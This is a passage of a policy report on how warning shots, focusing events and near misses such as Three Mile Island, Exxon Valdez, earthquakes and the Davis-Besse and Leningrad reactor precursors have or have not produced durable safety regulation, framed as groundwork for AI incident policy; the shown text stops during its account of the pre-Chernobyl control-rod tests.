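# When disasters and near misses led to lasting safety rules, and what that record implies for AI

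## What counts as a warning shot and as a policy response

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger evident while there is still time to act on it. Accidents, epidemics, attacks and scientific discoveries have all served as warning shots, and governments' responses have varied widely. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had no detectable effect on anyone's health, yet it permanently changed how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises reactors, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The COVID-19 pandemic led to about 22.1 million more deaths than expected between 2020 and 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *World health statistics 2026* (2026). Yet the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel set up by WHO and the World Bank, concluded in *The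 world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that the world is not safer from pandemics.

Many people who work on AI policy expect that a serious but survivable AI incident would push governments to act. Testing that expectation against history requires clear terms, because writers use "warning shot" and several related phrases to mean different things.

### Events that warn

The strictest definition comes from the *Warning shot* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects) by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. The entry gives "warning sign" as the term for any event that raises concern, whether or not it is a catastrophe, but notes that people sometimes use the two terms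 interchangeably.

*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), compiled by the research group AI Impacts with Jeffrey Heninger as main author, lists twelve entries from six fields: nuclear power, fossil fuels, ozone-destroying chemicals, genetically modified organisms, research on viruses and research on human subjects. It uses the looser term "warning sign", which covers any event that increases concern. Heninger follows the forum in reserving "warning shot" for events with large-scale harm, and uses "fire alarm" for events that create common knowledge that action is due. He rates each entry for harm and for relevance to the problem that activists were raising. Harm is low if nobody died, significant if some people died or the environment suffered severely, and catastrophic if the event killed most of the people it affected or left a large area uninhabitable.

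Three Mile Island is rated highly relevant, with harm "too small to measure". Only one of the twelve entries, the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, has a rating of global harm. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and Heninger warns that some of the sources behind them were not read thoroughly. Even so, they show that the strict definition excludes Three Mile Island and leaves almost no history to learn from. From here on, this report uses the wider definition, under which a warning shot may do great harm or none.

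A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as a chain of events that needed only one more to end in an accident. The events that did occur are "precursors". Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, whose abstract Schneier quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, stress chance instead, describing a near miss as an event that had some real chance of ending in disaster but happened not to. The difference matters in practice because a near miss stopped by a safeguard is some evidence that the safeguard works, while one that ended well by luck is not.

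Whether an event was a near miss also depends on which disaster it is compared with. Three Mile Island was an accident in terms of plant safety, because part of the reactor core melted, but it was a near miss in terms of a large release of radioactivity over Pennsylvania.

Officials and researchers have not settled whether near misses count as AI incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which found that regulations and databases differ on whether to include near misses and whether an incident requires actual harm. Older fields mostly count near misses. International aviation rules require investigators to look into them without assigning blame, and *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues that security-critical sectors generally define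 incidents to include near misses and other precursors.

Political scientists who study disasters use another term, the focusing event. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues including Thomas Birkland, quotes Birkland's definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later, and the harm falls, or could fall, on an identifiable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials get no head start in interpreting it. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know in advance whether a given event will change the political agenda.

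A focusing event can be sudden because its disclosure is sudden, even if the harm went on for years. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and news of it in 1972 set off the reaction. A warning shot also doesn't have to be a focusing event. Specialists may have worrying measurements for years before the public hears of them, and a danger that develops slowly is just as real.

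The term "fire alarm" concerns other people's opinions more than the danger itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, introduced it to the AI debate in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), which starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. People hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

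A ringing fire alarm gets people to leave even though, as Yudkowsky points out, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

Yudkowsky's thesis is that no such signal will come for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad range of human abilities. Grace (2021), in a reply, takes this to mean that no future development will make open alarm about AGI socially acceptable instead of embarrassing. That may be too stark, because people also come to accept a danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few of them speak up early despite some damage to their reputations. The distinction still matters because an event can persuade specialists that a danger is real without making it politically safe for a minister to act.

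### How an event becomes a policy

The standard account of what happens next comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace it to Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* and describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon pictured three streams that run through a political system largely independently of one another. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, sets them out:

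- The problem stream is the recognition that some condition calls for action by government. A disaster can bring this about, and so can public complaints about an existing programme.
- The policy stream (here, the proposal stream) is the work of analysts and experts on possible solutions. Proposals that are technically workable and easy to carry out do best.
- The politics stream takes in elections, interest groups, changes of office-holders and the public mood.

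When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a simple case. In 1989 the tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil, which drew national attention to tanker safety. The double hull, a second skin around the cargo tanks, was already available as a remedy. Public anger gave members of Congress a reason to vote for it, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased in double hulls.

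Someone has to join the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs, meaning "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may be legislators, civil servants, campaigners or academics. As Petridou and colleagues explain, after a focusing event they can argue that the disaster would not have happened, or would have been less severe, "if only" the government had taken a particular measure. The argument works best when that measure has already been drafted. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most policy windows close before anyone uses them.

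Signé reports the criticism that Kingdon's framework is flexible enough to describe almost any case, which makes it hard to test. This matters for historical comparison because, after a reform has passed, one can always say that the streams must have met. The framework is more useful for examining failed reforms and identifying which stream was missing.

### The path from event to rule

A warning shot leads to lasting protection in several steps. People notice the event and agree on a cause, and someone finds a remedy. The remedy's supporters then overcome the opposition, a government or another authority adopts rules, and the rules persist.

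People can notice an event without agreeing on its cause, though both noticing and agreeing belong to Kingdon's problem stream. Everyone noticed COVID-19, but its origin remained in dispute. As of the end of 2023, AI Impacts listed some efforts to ban risky virus research under the laboratory hypothesis, but no significant change in policy. Agreement on what or who caused an event (attribution) determines which "if only" argument people will believe, and without it each camp can draw its own lesson.

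The remedy often exists before the event but goes unused until the event gives someone a reason to adopt it.

Opposition tends to emerge late. Signé describes a refinement of Kingdon's theory by Herweg and colleagues, who split the policy window in two. In the "agenda window", a recognised problem and a solution combine into a proposal. In the "decision window", the proposal faces party discipline, vetoes and vote counts. A shocking event can get an idea through the agenda window but do little for it once bargaining starts and news coverage has shifted elsewhere. Øvald, another scholar whom Signé discusses, thinks the agenda window produces only a political commitment to do something, without a finished proposal.

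Adoption can also be partial. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 only after postponing its most contentious part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reported that the agreement had still not taken effect sixteen months later. By November 2026, governments were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

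Kingdon developed his original theory to explain how issues reach the agenda, so it does not cover persistence. Persistence is also the easiest step for observers to overlook, because news outlets cover signing ceremonies but usually not the loss of a budget line.

### Grading the response

A five-point scale lets readers compare responses across fields as different as nuclear power and virology. The scale is rough, and neither Kingdon nor Birkland proposed it.

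| Grade | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Attention or an inquiry only |
| 2 | Voluntary or non-binding measures |
| 3 | Binding rules |
| 4 | Binding rules with a body that enforces them |

The history of experiments on human subjects, as AI Impacts summarises it, shows how the grades work. In 1964 the public learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congressional hearings and lawsuits followed, and more research hospitals set up committees to review such work, but no new law resulted, so the response rates a 2. The disclosures about Tuskegee and the Willowbrook study, in which researchers had deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis, led to the National Research Act of 1974. Institutions that receive federal money must now have an Institutional Review Board review their research on people.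 This response rates a 4, though the board usually belongs to the institution whose research it reviews.

A safety regime is a set of binding rules together with a body that checks compliance. The rules need not be law, so an industry association can run a safety regime if its members cannot in practice ignore it. A statute that nobody enforces does not count. The scale measures how binding a response is, not how demanding it is, so a duty to file a form and a duty to rebuild a plant can both score 4.

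The test for persistence is whether the measures were still in force and still funded ten years later, because their strength when adopted is a poor guide to what remains. A strong law can lapse or lose its inspectors, and a modest voluntary arrangement may become routine and outlive the people who designed it. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which found the world no safer from pandemics, would fail this test, because WHO and the World Bank created it in 2018 and its mandate ends in 2026. One of its last recommendations is to create a permanent body to track pandemic risk.

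Aim, meaning whether the rule addressed the danger that the event revealed, is another separate matter. Policy entrepreneurs already have solutions they want adopted, so they can use an event to promote one that has little to do with it. Petridou and colleagues give an example of entrepreneurs exploiting a crisis in this way. After September 11, George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate to argue that Saddam Hussein had firm links to al-Qaeda, and the invasion of Iraq followed. Using an event to address a different problem need not be harmful. Petridou and colleagues also cite a study in which COVID-19 forced health agencies to coordinate more closely, and reformers used this opportunity to improve treatment for people with drug addiction.

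Mad cow disease is a clearer example of a poorly aimed response. The disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, and genetic modification played no part. Yet in the years after it appeared in people, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries, and national bans added up to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts lists the disease as a contributor to that outcome but rates its relevance low. Its contribution is hard to judge because Heninger attributes the same moratorium to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody. The moratorium would score well on strength alone, but it did nothing to change cattle feed.

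## Whether bigger disasters bring stronger reform

When political scientists compared 85 countries, governments that had faced unusually severe disasters improved their protections no more than other governments did. A bigger disaster gets more news coverage and makes it harder for politicians to do nothing, but how governments respond seems to depend more on other things, such as whether organised experts already have a remedy to offer.

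### How attention rises and falls

Public interest in a problem can grow or fade while the problem stays much the same. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages. At first, some experts are alarmed but the public pays little attention. Downs thought that conditions are usually at their worst then, and gave poverty and racism in the United States as examples. Next, a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings "alarmed discovery" and great confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.

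The confidence fades as people learn how much money a solution would take and that large groups may have to give up something they value. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving. Interest then declines, because some people get discouraged or bored and others would rather not think about the subject. By this time a newer problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery, and the old one enters a long "twilight realm" in which it gets attention only now and then. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who sees the same rise and fall in news coverage of mass shootings and natural disasters.

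Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. Those problems tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and to result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also dull once the dramatic events stop. This implies that a danger most voters felt in their own lives would hold their attention longer.

Some of what governments create during public alarm outlasts it. Downs thought new agencies and programmes "almost always persist", though often with less money than the problem requires. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later test of the idea, reports that government organisational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

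Supporters and opponents of reform both know that policy windows are short. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes how policy entrepreneurs try to attach their proposals to the event during the alarmed discovery stage, while opponents try to slow things down until the discussion turns to costs. Opponents may be able to stop a reform through delay alone, without persuading anyone that the disaster was unimportant.

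### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

Birkland had set out his theory of focusing events two decades earlier in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some events attract more attention than others. He collected figures on each event's size, such as deaths and property damage, and on its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. In a lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), he listed the other factors in his model: the amount of news coverage, how people and groups mobilised to discuss the issue, and the tone of what they said about existing policy. He also examined what witnesses discussed in testimony to Congress.

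Birkland wanted to explain growth in the agenda, or how much more officials discussed a problem in the two years after an event. Officials can discuss a problem much more without passing a new law, and in 2019 Birkland stressed that a focusing event does not guarantee any change in policy.

The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland explained by saying that earthquakes involve more politics. Neither hazard has a mass movement behind it. The political scientist Peter May called such cases "policies without publics", in which technical experts are the main advocates, and earthquakes had far more of these experts. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineers later organised as well. With allies such as Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, they kept earthquakes on the agenda until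 Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. There was no similar federal programme for wind damage until 2004.

The congressional testimony shows the same difference. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. Witnesses on earthquakes also talked about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but otherwise they talked mainly about the federal programme to reduce earthquake damage, a continuing project that did not depend on the latest disaster.

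California legislators repeatedly acted on this expertise. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, they passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to laws on hospitals and on mapping earthquake faults. Birkland also traces two California laws of 1986 to the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, more than a thousand miles away, which suggests that reform does not depend on damage at home.

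Hurricane Andrew, which devastated southern Florida in 1992, is the best evidence for the view that bigger disasters bring stronger reform. Birkland found no other hurricane that had changed state policy as much as the major earthquakes had. The damage revealed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and showed that a single storm could cause catastrophic losses for insurers. Florida changed its codes and their enforcement and set up a hurricane catastrophe fund. From 1999 it also had a $10 million-a-year programme to reduce hurricane losses.

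The comparison can't prove that organised experts made the difference, because earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways too. Forecasters can warn people to leave before a hurricane but not before an earthquake, so safer buildings matter more for earthquakes. Engineers can also do much of the work of protecting a city from earthquakes, while protecting one from hurricanes often requires unpopular limits on where people may build.

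Oil spills and nuclear accidents suggest that reform also depends on how visible the harm is and how divided the politics already are. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Birkland judged that Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear power was already a highly polarised issue. That judgement fits Congress better than it fits the NRC, which did change how it supervised reactors.

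The size of the spill does not fully explain the reaction to the *Exxon Valdez* either. Birkland suggests that the same spill in a heavily industrialised area would have seemed like one more insult to the environment. He also doubts that it would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, before broadcasters could show the oiled Alaskan coast live to the whole country.

Birkland has since become less confident in his theory. He now calls the original version "rather mechanistic" and notes that he measured how much people discussed an event but not what they said about it. His definition also requires an event with a clear time and place, so it is doubtful whether COVID-19, a slow emergency that lasted years, qualifies. He also argues that large events become symbols, which each side can interpret to suit its goals. If so, people may find it harder to agree about a bigger disaster than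 a smaller one.

### Why famous disasters mislead

Birkland's list of earthquake laws starts with the laws and works back to the earthquakes that preceded them, so it omits earthquakes after which legislators did nothing. Histories of reform often have the same problem, because disasters that changed the law make better stories.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 serious shocks occur and 20 lead to a new law. Historians write about 90% of those 20 shocks but only 20% of the other 80.

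| Invented example | Led to a law | No law | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shocks | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Shocks that historians write about | 18 | 16 | 53% |

Readers of these histories know of 18 of the 20 successes (90%) and 16 of the 80 failures (20%). They conclude that about 53% of shocks (18 of 34) lead to a law, when the true rate is 20%.

The size of the error depends on how much more likely historians are to record a success than a failure. In this example, they are 4.5 times as likely. The true odds of success are 1 to 4, so the odds in the historical record are 4.5 to 4, which gives the same 53%. If historians were only twice as likely to record a success, the odds would be 2 to 4 and the apparent success rate 33%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a count of famous cases can't be used to estimate how often disasters lead to reform.

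The same bias can produce false explanations. If every well-known reform followed a disaster with many deaths, the deaths would look like the cause, even if the disasters that historians ignored had killed just as many people. Testing whether higher death tolls lead to reform requires a list of disasters compiled without regard to what governments did next.

### Disasters and reform in 85 countries

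Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, used such a list of 10,976 natural hazard events between 1970 and 2011, taken from the international disaster database EM-DAT. EM-DAT includes events that kill at least ten people, affect at least 100, or lead to a state of emergency or a call for international help.

They measured reform using reports that governments filed under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government scored its own progress from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) on 22 activities in five areas, including early warning and preparedness. The researchers averaged each country's scores for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015, and counted the difference as policy change.

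The study compared disasters with each country's own past, since a storm that is routine in one place may be exceptional in another. It divided a country's average disaster deaths in 2007–2011 by its long-term average, so a result of 2 means disasters were twice as deadly as usual. It did the same for the number of events, the number of people affected and economic losses, and repeated the analysis with long-term averages covering 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

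About three-quarters of the governments reported improvement and about a fifth reported decline. These changes were very weakly related to the frequency or severity of disasters, and the relation was, if anything, slightly negative. This held across different types of hazard and after adjusting for countries' incomes and starting scores. Economic losses were a partial exception. Governments reported more progress on preparedness and on making disaster risk a national priority after such losses, but this result varied with the choice of long-term average.

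Some countries fit the expected pattern and others contradict it. Economic losses were about 5.5 times the 30-year average in Chile and 3.4 times in Japan. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement of any country. Japan's did not change, even though its losses included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. The largest improvement, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland (now Eswatini), where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

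Nohrstedt offers two explanations in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*. After an emergency, arguments about blame and liability can get in the way of learning, and in poorer countries repeated disasters can use up the resources needed for prevention. The study did not test either explanation.

The evidence is limited because governments scored themselves and nobody outside checked most of the scores. Nohrstedt and colleagues reply that governments had little reason to exaggerate, since reporting was voluntary and no money depended on it. They also checked the reports of the two countries that had improved most. Still, officials in different countries may have meant different things by a 3 or a 4.

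The measure also misses reforms in other areas. Japan scored zero, but after Fukushima it changed its energy policy to rely less on nuclear power, as Nohrstedt acknowledges. And the study covers only eight years of policy, which may be too short for reforms that need new institutions or expensive construction.

More fundamentally, most events in EM-DAT are probably not focusing events in Birkland's sense. A flood that affects 100 people qualifies for the database, but most such floods never become national news. Averaging events over several years, and then averaging 22 activities, could easily hide one important law that followed one shocking disaster. Measuring deaths against a country's normal level can also make small numbers look dramatic. Australia's 21 deaths counted as nearly three times its normal level, and Canada's 15 as less than half. All 85 countries had some disasters during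 the period, so the study compares governments that faced more with governments that faced less and cannot show what a government would have done with none.

The results may not carry over to technology either. After an industrial accident, unlike a storm, there is usually a company to blame and a licence to withdraw. According to Galanis and colleagues, Birkland later found that natural disasters lead to policy learning less reliably than disasters that people cause. So although the study is good evidence against the idea that more suffering automatically produces more reform, it is weaker evidence about a rare accident with an obvious culprit.

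### What later studies found

In a follow-up study of cities, where officials are closer to the people affected, Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 (*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, 2022). Nearly half of the measures dealt with a type of disaster that had recently struck the region, such as flood defences after a flood. But once the researchers accounted for city size and national institutions, disasters explained little of the difference between cities.

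Deaths had almost no effect on later measures against the same type of disaster. Economic losses did lead to more measures, but only in countries with stable politics and civil services that hire on merit. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that costly disasters mobilise powerful economic interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources and less influence. Wealth may also explain part of the pattern, since rich countries have both more property to lose and more capable governments. Of the 229 cities in the most stable countries, 227 were in high-income ones.

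Two of the city findings support Downs and Birkland. Cities were more likely to act after recent disasters than after older ones, so the opportunity seems to fade. They also prepared mainly for the kind of disaster they had just experienced, so a city that has just flooded may be no better prepared for a heat wave. Cities with more frequent disasters took fewer measures against other hazards.

Studies of climate policy have mostly found that disasters have little effect. *Extreme weather and climate policy* (Rowan) examined national, international and local policies between 1990 and 2018 and found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms that cut emissions. *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action* (Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues, 2024) found that political parties in nine European countries gave no more attention to environmental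 policy after extreme weather. The study used more than 260,000 press releases by 68 parties, and the only effects were brief and among Green parties, according to CarbonCopy's *Study finds that extreme weather events do not draw political attention* (2024).

In *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022), a Concordia University news release, Rowan also points to organisation, noting that the fossil fuel industry was for a long time better organised than the groups campaigning against it. A disaster can win over the public without changing that imbalance.

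Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) go further in *Defocusing disasters?* and argue that the most severe disasters can reduce reform. In their mathematical model, a disaster has two opposing effects. It makes voters more worried about future climate risk, partly because people give too much weight to vivid recent events, and so increases demand for laws to cut emissions. It also destroys wealth. The more severe the disaster, the less the country produces and the less money the government has just when it needs to rebuild. If the damage is great enough, the government passes fewer climate laws even though voters want more.

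This result is easier to reach because the basic version of the model assumes that a disaster raises voters' estimate of the chance of another by the same amount, however severe it was. Voters do, though, expect a severe disaster to do more damage if it happens again.

The paper illustrates the model with six major storms that struck Western Europe within 35 days in 1990. In Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark, the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average. These four countries passed no laws to cut emissions until 1997, while other Western European countries began in 1990. Over the decade, the four countries had on average 0.3 fewer such laws than the comparison countries. Across Western Europe, public concern about global warming rose most where the damage was greatest relative to the economy.

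Galanis and colleagues present this as an illustration and say it does not prove cause and effect. Their caution is justified, because a gap of 0.3 laws in each of four countries is about one law in total. The mechanism is still plausible. It would apply most strongly where reform is expensive and the disaster has used up the money, and much less to a cheap rule that a regulator could issue in a few months.

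The climate studies also set a demanding test, because a law to cut emissions would not have protected Denmark from the next storm. A government that built sea walls instead was arguably responding to what had happened. Galanis and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 cases by Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray, which found that local policy changes after extreme weather were usually protective measures like these. Disasters seem more likely to prompt repairs to a particular weakness than action on a distant cause.

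### When events accumulate

Several smaller events might also bring about reform when one large event does not. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, tested this with US state policies for buying out flood-prone land. O'Donovan argued that an event's rarity matters less than the number of similar events before it, because repetition makes an ambiguous problem and its possible solutions easier to deal with.

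The results only partly supported the idea. Single events acted as triggers, as the standard theory holds. In an exploratory analysis, the accumulation of events over the three years before a state changed its policy also mattered. This is evidence that repetition helps, but not that a government needs several disasters to act.

Repetition helped in American states, but more frequent disasters brought no extra progress across 85 countries. One likely reason for the difference is that O'Donovan studied a single hazard with a specific remedy that states could simply adopt, while Nohrstedt and colleagues counted floods, earthquakes, epidemics and other hazards together and looked for progress on 22 activities. A second flood strengthens the case for buying out flood-prone land but does little for earthquake safety.

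Policymakers can also draw on proposals from earlier events, even if those events changed nothing at the time. *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) recommends studying events in series for this reason and gives aviation security as an example. Legislators debated security measures after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. When the government rapidly tightened aviation security after September 11, many of the ideas it used came from those debates.

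## How near misses are read, and when they are acted on

Near misses are far more common than disasters, so in principle they are the easiest way to learn about a danger. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University says in a news release on Newswise that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, but very few of these errors end in an accident. Tinsley, who studies how organisations make decisions, says that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses. Organisations often fail to learn from these near misses.

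Part of the reason is that a harmless event can look like proof either that a disaster is close or that the safeguards work, and most people find the second reading more natural.

### Warning or reassurance

Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, argues that both readings can be rational, depending on what a person already knows. Safety professionals usually know roughly how often a dangerous practice ends in an accident. If they know that one stuck valve in ten leads to a meltdown, then learning that valves stick three times a year instead of once triples their estimate of the risk. Most other people don't know the ratio, so for them each harmless incident is evidence that such incidents are usually harmless.

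A single near miss is almost no evidence of safety, though a long run of them is real evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plant manager thinks the chance of a stuck valve causing a meltdown is either one in ten or one in a thousand, and considers the two equally likely. If a valve sticks and nothing happens, the probability of the one-in-ten rate falls from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. After twenty harmless incidents in a row, it falls to about 11%. This calculation assumes that the next valve will stick under the same conditions as the last.

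People seem to take more comfort from near misses than this reasoning allows. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. An organisation that judges its managers this way will not hold anyone accountable for a near miss.

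In a second set of studies, participants chose between options that differed in risk. Those who had information about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so the updating in the valve example does not seem to explain the result. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of risk comes from associations, while estimates of probability come from applying rules.

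How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they hear about it. In Dillon's *Close encounters*, a near miss is "resilient" if people see it as a disaster avoided and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and the same hurricane can be either. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) tested reactions to a hurricane threat. People who had heard about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious signs of harm. Hearing about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

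Sandman summarises the research as showing that people who hear about a "vulnerable" near miss, one that almost became a disaster, take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. Describing how close a disaster came may therefore only cancel the false reassurance that a near miss can give. Sandman makes an exception for events as vivid and frightening as Three Mile Island. The public saw it as a serious accident, while the nuclear industry saw it as a false alarm that showed how safe its plants were.

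These experiments mostly asked people to make hypothetical choices, but airlines' records show a similar pattern. Madsen and researchers from Georgetown University studied safety data from 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They learned from near misses only when the risk was obvious, as with fires on board or ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid less attention to events such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. Airlines thus learned least from near misses about the kinds of accident they had not yet had, for which a warning would have been most useful.

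Lists of missed warnings are as selective as histories of reform. Sandman notes that after a tank explodes, investigators almost always find earlier near misses, but nobody checks whether the tanks that didn't explode had just as many. The cases below can therefore show where a warning got lost, but not how often a near miss leads to a disaster.

### Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator, which normally carries heat away from the reactor. The cooling water around the core heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then failed to close, so coolant kept escaping. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the accident at Three Mile Island began in almost exactly the same way.

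The instruments were confusing because the pressure was falling, which suggested a leak, while the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. According to the President's Commission that later investigated Three Mile Island, the operators apparently trusted the water level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, and there were no serious consequences.

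The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, both investigated. Engineers at the company understood the danger. The NRC's record of the commission's hearings lists a document by one of them, Joseph Kelly, on guidance to customers about the emergency pumps, and two memos by another, Bert Dunn. More than a year before Three Mile Island, Dunn warned that the same failure at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Colleagues worried that leaving the pumps on might fill the whole system with water and cause a different problem, and the company had not settled the question when the accident happened.

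The supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and the regulator, the NRC, each had the information, but neither had told other utilities what operators should do. In March 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same supplier, made the same mistake while it was running close to full power. Secrecy was not the main reason the information had failed to reach them.

### Leningrad and Ignalina before Chernobyl

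In the Soviet Union, secrecy made such failures more likely. According to a history quoted in the blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, Soviet power reactors had at least thirteen serious accidents before Chernobyl, and officials hid them even from the industry's own managers and operators. In one of these accidents, in 1975, part of the core melted in a reactor at the Leningrad plant. It was an RBMK, the type that later exploded at Chernobyl.

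The authorities changed the rules afterwards. Nuclear Engineering International describes new limits on the "reactivity margin", a measure of how much control the rods in the core provide, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limits were meant to help them keep power evenly distributed across the core. Their documents did not mention that, with too small a margin, the emergency shutdown system could raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it.

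Operators had received a rule without the most important reason for it, and people are more willing to bend a rule that seems meant to keep a plant running smoothly than one that prevents an explosion. Historians are still working out how much else the operators learned. Yusov (2024), in *Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля*, examines whether the investigators' findings and recommendations reached staff at other plants, especially Chernobyl.

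A clearer warning came in December 1983, when tests of new RBMK reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl showed that lowering the control rods could speed up the chain reaction at the bottom of the core. The core was 7 metres high. Each control rod had a 6.2-metre section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a 4.5-metre graphite section. When an operator fully withdrew a rod, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with about 1.25 metres of water above and below it. Lowering the rod again pushed graphite into the bottom of the core, where it displaced water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing section arrived to slow it.

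The test results gave reason for both concern and reassurance. According to a Soviet document translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, lowering 24 emergency rods at first raised reactivity by 0.03β, or 3% of the increase that would make the chain reaction run away almost instantly. But when the testers dropped all the rods at once, including some already partly inserted, they saw no increase. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that a full emergency shutdown would work. But it would work only if enough rods were already partway into the core, and very few were on the night of the Chernobyl accident.

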